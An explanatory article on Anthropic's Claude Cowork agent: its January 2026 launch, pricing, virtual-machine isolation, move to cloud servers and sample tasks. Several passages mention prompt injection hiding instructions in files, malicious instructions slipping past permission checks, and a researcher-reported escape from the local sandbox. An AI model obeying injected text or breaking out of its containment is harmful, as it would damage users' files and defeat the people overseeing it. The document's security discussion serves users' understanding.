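# How Claude Cowork worked at its January 2026 launch

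## What Cowork was and why Anthropic built it

Claude Cowork was an AI program for office work that Anthropic released on 12 January 2026. The user chose a folder on a Mac and described a result in ordinary words. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then read, changed and created files in that folder to produce it. *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, gave the examples of sorting and renaming everything in a downloads folder, making a spreadsheet of expenses from a pile of screenshots, and drafting a report from scattered notes.

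Only subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan could use the first version of Cowork. Cowork now runs its tasks on Anthropic's servers, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. In September 2026, the company began merging it into ordinary Claude chat, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (2026).

### Answering and acting

Cowork was an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. If a user asked it to tidy a downloads folder, it moved the files itself, whereas a chatbot would suggest subfolders and naming rules and leave the user to move the files.

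Cowork worked in a loop. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the model drew up a plan, carried out the steps (several at once where it could), checked its own work and asked the user for help if it got stuck. On launch day, the British programmer and blogger Simon Willison asked it which of his recent blog drafts were closest to ready, leaving out any he had already published, as he describes in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026). Cowork found 46 files from the past three months in his drafts folder, then ran 44 searches of his website to see which had been published. Willison had told it to check by searching the site, but the model chose what to search for and how many searches to run.

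Cowork also required less back-and-forth than chat, where the user sends a message, waits for the reply and then sends the next one. It could work for half an hour, an hour or sometimes longer without anyone telling it to continue, and the user could add messages in the meantime, according to Every's *Vibe Check* (2026), a review by a newsletter company whose staff got the product a few hours early. Anthropic compared this to "leaving messages for a coworker". In *Cowork, a research preview*, a tutorial for the launch version, the company advised people to stay in ordinary chat for quick questions and for exploratory work where they were still thinking a problem through.

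Felix Rieseberg, who led the engineering of Cowork, explained the difference to his father, who insisted on using chat even for programming. In Latent Space's *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*, Rieseberg recalled asking him to picture a programmer whose employer provides no computer and emails code back and forth. That arrangement would be hopeless even if the programmer were excellent.

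Letting Claude act on a computer is riskier than asking it for advice. A misjudged action may already have changed a file by the time anyone notices it, whereas a user can ignore bad advice.

### The trouble with the terminal

By January 2026, Anthropic already sold an agent, Claude Code, and programmers were very fond of it. But Claude Code originally ran in a terminal, a window for typing commands to the computer, and most office workers have never opened one.

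A command line is a way of running a computer by typing instructions instead of clicking on icons and menus. Each instruction has a name and an exact grammar. To look for Willison's drafts, for instance, Cowork ran a command that started with `find`, followed by the folder's location and conditions including `-mtime -90`, which limits the search to files changed in the last 90 days. People can do nearly anything with a computer if they know this language, but those who don't are left with a mostly blank window and no menu to browse.

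People using Claude Code did not have to write such commands, since they could type a request in plain English and the model would work out the commands. The blogger Zvi argued in *Claude Coworks* that the obstacle was almost entirely perception, because a command line and a chat box both take text in and give text out, but the command line looks like it is for experts.

That is right about the conversation, but it leaves out what surrounds it. A newcomer first had to find the terminal and install things through it, then respond to the agent's requests for permission. Rieseberg gave the example of a lawyer asked to approve installing Homebrew, a tool that programmers use to install other software on a Mac. The lawyer can click yes or no, but has no good way to judge the consequences of either answer. Cowork could skip that question because it ran its commands inside a virtual machine, a simulated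 computer kept apart from the real one.

The name "Claude Code" put off non-developers, as did the product's interface, Nolan wrote in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (2026). Willison had been saying for some time that the product needed a name that wouldn't scare them away.

### From Claude Code to Cowork

Press accounts of Cowork's origin give different dates for Claude Code's release. VentureBeat and The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter essay *Claude Code Coded Claude Cowork* both put it in late 2024, which is too early. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced the tool to the public as a "limited research preview" on 24 February 2025, according to Willison's note on the announcement, also titled *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025). The late-2024 date probably refers to the internal release, since The Pixel Pioneers' *How Claude Code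 is built* (2025) reports that Anthropic staff got a version to try in November 2024. Nolan's *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (2026) gives a third date, February 2024, which must be a mistake because Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, didn't join Anthropic until September 2024.

Cherny and his colleagues had built Claude Code for writing software, but people also used it for other things. When Cowork came out, Cherny listed some of these uses in a post on X that VentureBeat quoted: researching holidays, building slide decks, cleaning up email, cancelling subscriptions, recovering wedding photos from a hard drive, monitoring plant growth and controlling an oven.

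Cherny, who headed the product and had an interest in promoting it, attributed this variety to Anthropic having the best agent and the best model. Willison's more useful explanation was that Claude Code could do any job that a computer can do by running code or terminal commands, which covers almost everything, "provided you know what you're doing with it". An agent that can run commands to test a program can also run commands to sort photographs. The restriction to software came from how Claude Code was packaged and who felt able to use it, not from the underlying technology.

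Anthropic saw the same thing in its own offices. According to its product page, *Claude Cowork*, its marketing and data teams had started using Claude Code instead of the Claude chat window because Claude Code could handle longer jobs with many steps.

Rieseberg made up his mind over the Christmas holiday of 2025, he said in a podcast interview the following April, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic Just Changed Software Again*. On social media he kept seeing newsletters and tutorials that taught non-technical people where to find the terminal so that they could use Claude Code. He reasoned that if people would go to that much trouble for a tool that nobody designed for them, many more must be willing to use an easier version. Cherny then told him to ship something, probably by Friday. Rieseberg negotiated an extension to Monday, and the launch did fall on a Monday.

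Cowork came from a business plan as well as a hunch. Cherny told Nolan that it was "just kind of obvious" as the next step, and that Anthropic prefers to try its products on technical customers first so that the wider public gets something built on a tested foundation. That argument is reasonable for the agent's abilities but weaker for its safety, because programmers are unusually good at noticing when a command is about to do damage, and most of the people Cowork was meant for could not read the commands at all.

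Rieseberg's team built Cowork by giving Claude Code a virtual machine to work in and putting a graphical interface on top. When people asked Willison how the two products differed, he answered "not a lot". Claude Code showed the user each command, whereas Cowork showed a short label when it was running one, and the user could click to see the detail.

### Ten days, and who wrote the code

The team built Cowork in about a week and a half, a figure Rieseberg confirmed during a livestream at the launch. The figure spread quickly because Cherny also said on X that Claude Code had written all of Cowork.

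The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* gives a slightly softer version, in which Cherny says that Claude Code wrote "pretty much" all the code. Either way, Claude Code, directed by people, wrote the program that brought the same agent to a new audience.

In *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself*, Rieseberg told Axios that the people building Cowork described what they needed, left the implementation to Claude and steered as it went along. They spent more time making decisions about the product and its architecture (which parts it should have and how they should fit together) than writing individual lines of code. According to Latent Space, the engineers ran several copies of Claude Code at once.

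Rieseberg has since tried to qualify the ten-day figure. He told Latent Space that Anthropic had been prototyping this kind of product for "easily a year and a half", and that Cowork came from picking the right pieces out of those prototypes. The largest piece was Claude Code, which his team never considered rebuilding. He compared the job to making a website with React, a library of ready-made components, where nobody counts the years that went into React. Reviewers at Every also learned that the team had been prototyping Claude Code for non-coding work before Christmas, and that the holidays only made them hurry. The Decoder took the ten-day figure to refer mainly to the front end, the part the user sees.

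Anthropic spent the ten days choosing, joining and finishing parts that mostly existed already. That is still very fast for a product of this size. Rieseberg has never said that the company built Cowork from scratch in that time.

The Algorithmic Bridge objected instead to the word "all". Building a product also requires noticing that office workers want it and judging whether each version is any good, and a count of who wrote which line leaves that work out. The essay also suggested that Claude Code had an advantage because it was working on its makers' own code, with engineers who knew the tool as well as anyone. Both points seem right, and neither contradicts Cherny, who was talking about code.

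Cowork was built so quickly that the interface people installed in January was less than two weeks old, though the agent underneath it had been in public use for almost a year.

### What "research preview" meant

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, an early public version with known defects. The company said it did this to learn what people would use Cowork for and how they thought it could be better. It encouraged them to try things they did not expect to work.

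Releasing products as previews also helped Anthropic learn how people used them. It had released Claude Code as a preview in 2025 to learn how programmers used it, and found that they also used it to plan holidays and handle email. That unexpected finding led Anthropic to build Cowork. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), published that July, used an automated system to sort 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May by type of work. A third were business operations, such as reconciling spreadsheets or combining scattered updates into one report. Writing and other content made up 16.4%, and software development, the original purpose of the underlying agent, made up 8.7%.

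Anthropic promised little in return. It said it would improve Cowork rapidly and look for more ways to make it safer, and that it planned to let sessions sync between devices and to bring the product to Windows. The launch post gave no dates and no assurance about how reliably Cowork would work. Cherny called it "early and raw", much as Claude Code had felt at its own launch.

Anthropic warned that Claude could delete files on the user's computer if instructed to. Because Claude might misread an instruction, Anthropic asked people to be very clear whenever deletion was a possibility. It also warned of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a web page or file to make the AI follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Anthropic said it had built defences against this, and added that the safety of agents acting in the real world was "still an active area of development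 in the industry". It recommended precautions, particularly while people were learning how Cowork worked.

In *Using Cowork safely*, a help page online by February, Anthropic said that the chance of a successful attack was "non-zero" and that users remained responsible for everything Claude did on their behalf, including messages it sent and purchases it made.

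## Getting access and starting a task

People who were willing to accept those terms still needed a Mac and a subscription to the Max plan. On launch day, a new user had to:

1. subscribe to Max, at $100 or $200 a month;
2. install the Claude app for Mac, or update an existing copy;
3. click "Cowork" in the sidebar, next to the tabs for Chat and Code;
4. choose "Work in a folder" and pick a folder;
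5. describe the result they wanted and send the message.

None of this involved a terminal. The folder was optional, according to Willison, but much of what set Cowork apart from chat depended on it.

According to the *Claude Cowork FAQ* from Kuse, which has a competing product, the first version also needed a stable internet connection for the whole session, and the session ended if the user closed the app. The connection was necessary because the Claude model ran on Anthropic's servers, even though the work on the files took place on the Mac. Anthropic also warns on its help page that a task running on the user's own computer may end if the computer goes to sleep.

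A user could therefore leave the desk while Cowork worked, but couldn't shut the laptop. Anthropic began to remove this restriction on 7 July 2026 by running sessions on its own servers, as it announced in *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*. Since 6 October, all new tasks on individual plans have run there, and Anthropic has removed the setting that kept them on the user's computer.

People on other plans could join a waitlist, which Anthropic described in its launch post as "for future access". The post gave no date and offered no trial in the meantime. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Cowork is a more accessible version of Claude Code* (2026) also mentioned the waitlist on launch day.

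### The opening screen

Cowork opened on a box for typing a request, with a few suggested tasks to click on. Anthropic called these "prompt builders" in its launch tutorial, and its four examples were "Create a file", "Crunch data", "Organize files" and "Prep for the day". They gave newcomers a menu, which a terminal lacks, and some idea of what the product was for. "Organize files" needed only a folder, but "Prep for the day" was presumably of little use until the user connected a calendar or an email account.

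Willison's launch-day screenshots of a task under way show a "+ New task" button in the left sidebar, above a list of the user's tasks. A notice beside the list reads, "These tasks run locally and aren't synced across devices".

A selector below the reply box showed which version of Claude was in use. Willison's was set to Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released on 24 November 2025 and described at the time as its most powerful model, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. At the bottom was a reminder in small print that Claude can make mistakes and that users should double-check its responses. This mattered more in Cowork than in chat because Cowork could also rename the files in a user's folder.

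### Cowork or chat

The user had to choose between Chat and Cowork before typing anything. Anthropic recommended Cowork for work that was in the user's own files, involved a lot of material or many sources, or would take longer than an ordinary chat. It recommended Chat for people who wanted to stay involved throughout.

Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat* later summed this up as the difference between steering and delegating. Anthropic's *Best practices for getting started with Claude Cowork* suggests considering whether the user would describe the request as a task or as a question. In its examples, asking how to write a VLOOKUP, a spreadsheet formula that finds a value in a table, is a job for chat, while asking Claude to replace every VLOOKUP in a set of spreadsheets with a different formula is a job for Cowork. Likewise, chat can suggest what to cover in a business review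 meeting, while Cowork can read three months of meeting notes and build the slides.

The choice between chat and Cowork doesn't depend on how hard the subject is. A hard question about tax law belongs in chat if the user only wants an answer, and renaming 200 photographs belongs in Cowork even though each one is easy to rename.

The test works less well for someone with a folder of research notes who isn't yet sure what to make of them. Cowork could work with the files directly, but the user may still need chat to think the notes through. In January, a wrong guess was a nuisance because users couldn't switch between the two in the middle of a conversation. A user who realised halfway through a chat that Claude ought to be editing the files had to open the other tab and explain everything again. Choosing Cowork for a small question also used up a subscriber's allowance faster than chat did.

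### Wording a request

Anthropic advised users to describe a complete task with "a specific end state", meaning a result that either exists or doesn't when the work stops. Its tutorial compared two requests about the same pile of reading:

- Weak: "help me understand this research"
- Better: "Analyze these documents and create a slide deck with the three main themes"

Either a one-paragraph summary or a forty-page report would satisfy the first request. In chat, this hardly matters, because the user can read the first attempt, say it is too long or too technical, and get another within a minute. In Cowork, the user might come back after half an hour to find a long document of the wrong kind. The second request specifies the format and the number of themes, so Claude can tell when it has finished and check its work against the request.

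Even the better request leaves out many details, such as who will see the slides and how many there should be. A more specific example in the same tutorial is a request to summarize each contract in a named folder, covering key terms, renewal dates and obligations. Anyone could check a summary by looking up the renewal date in the contract.

Cowork could ask questions before it started, so a vague request could still turn out well. Anthropic suggested "organize your desktop" as a first experiment and told users to expect a few questions about how they wanted things grouped. The tutorial also recommended starting with clearly bounded tasks, such as tidying one folder, and moving on to larger projects once users had a sense of what Cowork handled well.

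Anthropic's sample requests have since become much longer. One on the current product page is for a weekly marketing presentation. It specifies the source of each set of figures, the contents of each slide, and the folder where the file should go. It also includes instructions to flag anything that moved by more than 10% and to note any figures Claude couldn't retrieve. The last instruction is worth copying, because a missing number is easy to overlook in a presentation that otherwise looks finished.

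### Wider access

Anthropic quickly opened Cowork to more people. The dates up to February come from Anthropic's updates to its launch post, and most later dates come from its release notes.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Cowork, and where |
|---|---|
| 12 January | Max subscribers, on a Mac |
| 16 January | Pro subscribers, at $20 a month |
| 23 January | Team and Enterprise customers |
| 10 February | Windows users on any paid plan |
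| 9 April | General availability on Mac and Windows |
| 30 June | Linux users, in a beta (test) version |
| 7 July | Web and mobile users, in beta, starting with Max |

Pro subscribers on the waitlist waited four days for access. The Windows version arrived just over four weeks after launch, and Anthropic said it could do everything the Mac version could.

Anthropic doesn't mention the Linux version in its release notes. The date comes from Snapcraft's *Desktop for Claude (Unofficial)*, a download page for an independent app whose developer directs people to the official one. It is consistent with Mitchell (2026), who reported the release on 2 July in *Anthropic launches Claude Desktop beta for Linux users*. The beta supports only Ubuntu 22.04 or later and Debian 12 or later. Anthropic says in its documentation that other Debian-based systems may work but that it hasn't officially tested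 them.

Cowork added phone access in two stages. From 17 March, Max subscribers could manage Cowork tasks from the Claude phone app, and Pro subscribers followed within two days. The July release let people use Cowork without the desktop app, which helped employees who weren't allowed to install it. Users still needed the desktop app to work on files stored on their own computers.

People who don't pay for Claude had a much longer wait. Anthropic's help page still lists Cowork as a feature of paid plans.

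### Whether it was worth the price

Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, paid $100 to try Cowork in its first week. Its reviewer liked several of the results but found that Cowork "didn't overhaul how I use my computer day to day", and complained that nearly every step triggered a permission request. The reviewer concluded that Cowork was not worth $100 a month but could be worth $20. By the time the review came out, subscribers to the $20 Pro plan already had access.

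This is one person's opinion after a few days, but it seems about right for somebody who would subscribe only to get Cowork. It applies less to people who already had Max for other reasons, such as heavy use of Claude Code, because they got Cowork at no extra charge. Every's reviewers called Cowork worth exploring for Max subscribers with some patience, and told anyone who needed a polished product to give it a few weeks.

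The $20 and $100 plans also bought different amounts of work. As The Decoder's *Anthropic opens Claude Cowork AI agent to all Pro subscribers* reported, Anthropic warned Pro users that they might reach their usage limits faster, because Cowork consumes more tokens than chat. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies use them to measure usage. A Cowork task uses a lot of them because it takes so many steps. (The Decoder gave the price of Max as $200, which was the higher of its two levels.)

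Even Max subscribers could reach their usage limits. Kuse's page advises those who often did to combine related work into fewer sessions and to save Cowork for tasks that needed file access or a long time to run.

Pro therefore suited people who wanted to tidy a folder now and then, and Max suited those who planned to delegate work every day. Anthropic now gives similar advice on its product page, recommending Pro, still $20 when paid monthly, for quick tasks such as organising a folder, and Max, at $100, for longer and more complex ones. The $200 option is now a separate plan called Ultra.

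People who paid $100 on launch day just to try Cowork got a poor deal, since the same product cost $20 by the end of the week. They had no way to know this, because Anthropic hadn't said when people on the waitlist would get access.

### The merger with chat

In July, Anthropic put Cowork and chat on the same home screen, where users selected "Chat" or "Cowork" in the message box. On 16 September, it began to remove that choice.

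In *Anthropic merging Claude Cowork with chat*, Hall (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that people who had used Cowork and Claude Design, a separate tool for visual work, "told us the frustrating part was deciding where a task belonged". Work started in one place also didn't carry over to the other. Both complaints applied to the January version, which had separate tabs and no way to switch between them.

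In the merged product, every conversation starts as a chat, and Claude uses Cowork's abilities when a request needs them. Existing chats and Cowork tasks carry over. Claude Code remains separate. Anthropic started with Pro and Max subscribers and said that Team and Free plans would follow, according to Nolan. People who don't have the merged product yet still see the two options in the message box.

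Nolan pointed to cost as a possible drawback. If Claude treats simple questions as jobs for an agent, answering them could become much more expensive. She cited a study by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab in which agentic coding tasks used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as simple chat reasoning tasks. That figure may not hold for office work, and the extra cost arises only when Claude misjudges what a question needs. Anthropic seems to expect some misjudgements, since it advises people who often reach their usage limits to tell Claude when they want a quick answer rather than a file.

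## What Cowork could reach on the computer

Cowork could read and change files only in folders that the user had connected. After the user clicked "Work in a folder" and picked one, four things happened:

1. The Claude app started a virtual machine on the Mac, running Linux, an operating system common on servers.
2. The app mounted the folder in the virtual machine, which made it appear there without copying it.
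3. Claude ran its commands inside the virtual machine, where it could see the folder but not the rest of the user's files.
4. When a command renamed, edited or deleted something in the mounted folder, it did so to the real file on the Mac.

A user who asked Cowork to tidy a downloads folder could open that folder in Finder, the Mac's file browser, and see the new arrangement immediately. The user had no untouched copy to go back to unless they had made one beforehand.

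Claude could see the chosen folder and the user's `.claude` folder, which holds Claude's settings. The app mounted both, according to Anthropic's May 2026 engineering article *How we contain Claude across products*. Login details stayed in the keychain, the Mac's password store, and never entered the virtual machine.

### A virtual machine that users never saw

Cowork ran a virtual machine. The Claude app downloaded the machine, started it and mounted the folder by itself, while new users saw only the message "Setting up Claude's workspace". Some early reviews said that Cowork needed no virtual environment, but they were right only that users didn't have to set one up themselves.

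When Willison tested Cowork on his blog drafts, he noticed that its first command looked for them in `/sessions/zealous-bold-ramanujan/mnt/blog-drafts`. Personal folders on a Mac have paths that start with `/Users`, so Claude was evidently working somewhere else. In the path, `zealous-bold-ramanujan` was a random name for the session, `mnt` is the usual Linux abbreviation for "mount", and `blog-drafts` was the folder he had picked. Willison guessed that Anthropic was using a container, a lighter form of isolation in which programs get their own files but share the core of the operating system with the rest of the computer.

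He then had Claude Code look through the Claude app's files. It found that the app used Apple's Virtualization framework, the part of macOS that runs virtual machines, and downloaded its own version of Linux. The isolation was stronger than he had guessed. A virtual machine has its own operating system core, so a program that takes over everything inside it still has to get through the virtualization software to reach the Mac.

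Willison also asked Cowork to describe the computer it was running on, and published both answers under his username, simonw (2026), in *Linux Container Environment Report*. The machine ran Ubuntu 22.04, a version of Linux, and had four processor cores, 3.8 GB of memory, two 10 GB disks and about 1,200 software packages. Cowork required macOS 13 or later and a Mac with one of Apple's own chips, which ruled out older Macs with Intel processors.

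Claude wrote both of these descriptions and got at least one detail backwards. Its diagram placed the Linux machine inside Bubblewrap, a Linux tool that restricts what a program can see. A reader questioned this, and another user's separate inspection suggests that Bubblewrap is inside the Linux machine.

Statements from Anthropic support the main finding independently of Claude's account of itself. On launch day, Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that commands ran in "a full virtual machine with only user-selected folders mounted in". Anthropic also mentioned an "isolated VM" in its release note for 12 January.

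### What ran on the Mac and what ran at Anthropic

Only part of the work happened on the Mac, although the app displayed a notice that tasks "run locally." Claude's commands ran on the Mac, and the files stayed there. The record of each session also stayed there, according to Anthropic's launch tutorial. But the Claude model ran on Anthropic's servers, so the app had to send it the text of any document it read.

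Cowork sent data from the Mac to Anthropic as Claude looked at it, rather than uploading a whole folder when the user connected it. Willison's first command listed only the names, sizes and dates of his recent drafts. Cowork then opened drafts to see what they were about, which required sending their text to Anthropic.

Claude could reduce the amount of data passed to the model by writing a script. To add up a column of expenses, for example, the script could go through every row on the Mac and pass only the total to the model. Claude would probably still read a few rows first to find out what the columns contained. The user chose the folder but not the method, and had no simple way to tell in advance which files Claude would open.

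In terms of privacy, connecting a folder to Cowork was much like attaching its contents to a chat. Someone who wouldn't paste a client's contract into Claude had no good reason to let Cowork read it, even though the contract stayed in its folder.

### Why Claude got its own computer

In early March 2026, after users complained about the virtual machine, Felix Rieseberg gave three reasons for it on Hacker News.

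His first reason was that Claude solves many problems by writing programs, and needs a computer to do this. He told Latent Space later that month that most people's laptops have neither Python nor Node.js, two common tools for running such programs. Claude could install whatever it needed in the virtual machine without changing the user's own computer. This also suited offices where the IT department decides what employees may install.

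The second was that a virtual machine allowed firmer guarantees about what Claude could and couldn't do. Rieseberg said that other ways of isolating a program were less satisfactory, but his post didn't make the reason clear. Anthropic's engineering article gives part of the reason. In Claude Code, a program outside the isolated area decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions. A tired user or a cleverly worded malicious instruction could get that program to run a command without them. The first version of Cowork ran the entire agent inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant an exception.

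Rieseberg's third reason was safety for people who, like the lawyer in his Homebrew example, cannot judge whether a command is dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes all the temporary files in a folder and its subfolders. The command that Cowork ran on Willison's drafts had the same form, but with `ls` in place of `rm`. An office worker asked to approve either command would have to know that `ls` lists files and `rm` deletes them.

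People who understand permission requests may still stop reading them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up, which Rieseberg called "approval fatigue". A boundary that holds without anyone's approval is better protection, both for these people and for those who don't understand the requests. Of his three arguments, this seems the strongest for a product aimed at office workers.

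Even with the virtual machine, Claude still asked for permission. According to the launch tutorial, it asked before writing to a folder, and Tech Brew's reviewer complained about being asked at nearly every step. The virtual machine made running commands without asking safer for the rest of the Mac, but not for the files the user had connected.

### What it cost the user

The best-known complaint was about disk space. In March, mystcb submitted *Anthropic Cowork feature creates 10GB VM bundle on macOS without warning* to Hacker News. One person had clicked on the Cowork tab by accident, never used it, and found the bundle a week later. Another edited video on a Mac with a 512 GB disk, where free space often fell from 50 GB to 1 GB, so 10 GB mattered a good deal.

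Rieseberg answered on Hacker News that the virtual machine was "a real trade-off" and that the team had ideas for people who didn't want Cowork, or didn't want it in a virtual machine. He told Latent Space that the file took up less than the 10 GB macOS displayed, because the app stored it without its empty space. He admitted that most users wouldn't care about the difference.

Willison found that the main disk was 75% full, or about 7 GB of real data, and that the second disk was almost empty. Rieseberg was therefore probably right that the true figure was below 10 GB, at least on a new installation, but 7 GB is still a lot to download for someone who clicked on a tab by mistake. Rieseberg's reply also didn't explain why there was no warning.

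Other users had trouble getting Cowork to work at all:

- One ran the Claude app on a Mac that was itself a virtual machine. Cowork couldn't start a second one inside it, and showed only cryptic messages about Apple's framework. In March this person still hadn't managed to try the product.
- Another found that Cowork interfered with Cloudflare Warp, a program that companies use to filter internet traffic. Both tried to take charge of looking up web addresses. The remedy was to quit Cowork, let Warp start first and then open the Claude app again.

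The virtual machine also took time to start. One of the hosts of Latent Space said it sometimes felt like 30 seconds. Rieseberg thought it should be quicker, but accepted that it would always be slower than running Claude directly on the Mac. A user who inspected the app at launch measured a startup time of about six seconds.

Companies objected that the security software many of them use to monitor programs on employees' computers could not see inside the virtual machine that confined Claude. Anthropic offered logs that administrators could collect afterwards, but acknowledged that these were no substitute for live monitoring.

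In the March discussion, someone from a small regulated company agreed with all three of Felix Rieseberg's reasons and asked Anthropic not to relax its standards, because data could leak out more easily if Cowork ran without the virtual machine. They also wanted better diagnostics for when the virtual machine failed to start. For an office that handles confidential records, the added protection is well worth 10 GB of disk space. The people who objected most were mainly programmers, who already had Claude Code and had little use for Cowork.

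### What the boundary left exposed

The virtual machine protected the rest of the Mac from whatever Claude did in the connected folder, but it did not protect the folder itself. Claude needed to change the files there to be useful, and the same access let it overwrite a good version of a document with a bad one, delete something the user wanted, or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Anthropic acknowledged in its engineering article that a compromised Claude could still damage what was in the folder, and said the aim was to make sure it could reach nothing else.

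The virtual machine allowed the user to connect a small folder or a large one, so how much of their data was protected depended on that choice. Connecting a folder of 40 receipts exposed only those receipts, while connecting the whole Documents folder exposed years of work, including subfolders the user might have forgotten about.

By May, Anthropic had added finer settings that let Cowork mount a folder for reading only, or for reading and writing but not deleting. The read-only setting would have suited many of the launch examples, such as summarising a set of contracts, as long as Claude could save the summary elsewhere.

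Connectors and the browser extension also gave Cowork access to data and websites outside the folder. If a user connected an email account, Claude could access its messages regardless of the virtual machine's isolation. With Claude in Chrome, it could operate websites in the user's browser.

The machine's access to the internet was limited too. On launch day, a user asked Cowork to fetch some websites he ran, and it refused because it couldn't verify that they were safe. He found that Cowork had a list of permitted sites, most of which distribute programming tools. Users could add other sites to the list, which Anthropic also used for ordinary Claude chat.

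### From the Mac to Anthropic's servers

Anthropic first relaxed the isolation in the original design while Cowork still ran on the user's computer. The whole agent had run inside the virtual machine, so if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork could not even explain what was wrong. Anthropic moved the agent out to run directly on the computer and kept the virtual machine only for running commands and programs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, if the virtual machine fails, Claude can still read and write files and fetch web pages, but cannot run code.

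Anthropic said that this change had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still confined any code that Claude ran. That is true for code, but permission rules in the Claude app now limited ordinary reading and writing of files. Such rules are a weaker barrier than a separate computer with only one folder in it.

The bigger change was the move to Anthropic's servers. They became the default in July 2026, according to Android Authority, and the only option for new tasks on individual plans in October. The files remain on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, and Claude reaches them through the desktop app.

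| Part of the work | January 2026 | New tasks on individual plans since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude model | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's servers |
| Commands and programs | Virtual machine on the Mac | Isolated environment on Anthropic's servers |
| Files in a connected folder | On the Mac | On the user's computer, with copies of needed files on Anthropic's servers |
| Record of the session | On the Mac | In the user's Claude account |

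When a task needs a file from a connected folder, Claude fetches a copy of only that file. If the user closes the desktop app, the task continues without access to the folder. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* also warns that very large files may be slower to work with, and that the cloud session keeps only the files Claude hands over at the end, not the working files it made along the way.

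Moving tasks to Anthropic's servers deals with most of the complaints from March. A task that runs there needs no Linux machine on the user's disk, and it can't fail because the user's Mac is itself a virtual machine. The move also keeps Claude's code further from the user's other files. In July, Wynne reported in *There is a sandbox escape vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Cowork* that researchers at the company Accomplish AI had escaped the local virtual machine and reached files all over a Mac without any permission request. Anthropic closed their report without issuing a fix, but running tasks in the cloud avoids the problem. The finding shows that Rieseberg's "hard guarantees" depended on Anthropic connecting the virtual machine to the Mac correctly. It concerned a version released months after launch, so the January version may not have had the same weakness.

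Users gave up some privacy in exchange. In January, Anthropic's servers received the text Claude read, but whole files and the session history stayed on the Mac. The servers now also store the session history and copies of the files Claude fetches. According to Anthropic's current guide, the company deletes the copies when the user deletes the session, though removing them from its storage systems can take up to 30 days. A privacy setting controls whether Anthropic may use the conversations to improve its models.

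Rieseberg still had doubts about this direction in March. He told Latent Space that Silicon Valley undervalued the local computer, and asked why everyone there used a MacBook instead of a Chromebook if the cloud was enough. He wasn't convinced that people would want a copy of their entire working life on somebody else's servers. There was also a practical obstacle, because some sites would lock a user's account if Cowork copied the login to the cloud and the same person appeared to be in two places.

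The current setup takes both concerns into account, since Claude copies files one at a time and uses a browser on the user's own computer. But individual subscribers can no longer keep the commands and the history on their own computers. Anthropic tells those who want new tasks to run only on their own computer to use the desktop version of Claude Code.

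## How a task ran from request to result

In January 2026, Claude usually began a Cowork task by asking the user a few questions. After the user answered, Claude made a plan, carried it out by running commands and short programs in the virtual machine, and saved the results in the user's folder. A sidebar listed the steps and files so the user could follow along.

### Questions and a plan

*AI Agents' Email Moment for Non-Coding Agile Practitioners* (Wolpers, 2026) describes a task run the day after launch. Stefan Wolpers, who trains project teams, asked Cowork to tidy a messy folder of 142 prompts he had collected for an online course, and pointed it to the course outline. Claude looked through the folder and read the outline, then asked him three questions. One was whether he wanted to end up with reorganised folders, an index of the prompts, or both. He chose both.

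Claude then proposed a plan. It would convert the files to Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists), sort them by use, match each one to a part of the course, and build an index. Wolpers approved the plan and Claude started work. Partway through, Anthropic's overloaded servers returned an error. Wolpers waited and tried again, and Claude continued from where it had stopped. In all, Wolpers made one request, gave three answers and approved one plan.

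Anthropic instructed Claude to ask multiple-choice questions before any real work in Cowork, unless the user had already made the requirements clear, according to an unofficial copy of the instructions on Mintlify, which hosts software documentation. If someone asked for a presentation, for instance, Claude was supposed to find out the audience, length, tone and key points. The copy dates from some weeks after launch, so the January wording may have differed, but it fits what Wolpers saw.

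According to Latent Space, Cowork planned further ahead than Claude Code and relied more on clarifying questions. That makes sense for a product whose users might walk away while a task ran. The suggested answers to those questions also helped people who hadn't thought about the choice. For example, Wolpers had asked for a tidy folder, and one suggested answer added an index.

Users had to answer some of the same questions in every new task. On 10 February, Anthropic added standing instructions, which let users describe their role and preferred format once, either for all sessions or for a particular folder.

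### Willison's drafts, step by step

Willison's launch-day request about his blog drafts was already specific, so Claude apparently saw no need for questions and went straight to the folder:

1. It used the `find` command to list recent Markdown, text and web-page files, which gave the 46 drafts.
2. It set about reading the drafts to learn their titles and subjects.
3. It ran the 44 searches of his website, nearly one per draft.
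4. It recommended three drafts and gave its reasons for each.

Claude's first choice was "Frequently Argued Questions about LLMs", a long piece that sets out common arguments about language models and Willison's replies. Claude had found no published version and thought the draft needed only a final review. Its second choice was a short piece about viewing the session logs of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Claude noticed that Willison had published something related on 25 December, but judged it to be a different piece.

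The third was a guide for plugin developers on upgrading to a new version of Datasette, Willison's database software. Claude had found the announcement of that version on his blog, but not the guide.

Willison was pleased with the answer, but the third suggestion was wrong. He had already published the guide in the Datasette documentation and had never meant it for his blog. Claude had searched where he told it to, and the guide looked like a blog draft because it was in a folder called `blog-drafts`. Willison could correct the mistake from memory, and it did no harm because he had only asked for suggestions. If he had asked Cowork to publish whatever was ready, the same mistake could have put a duplicate on his site.

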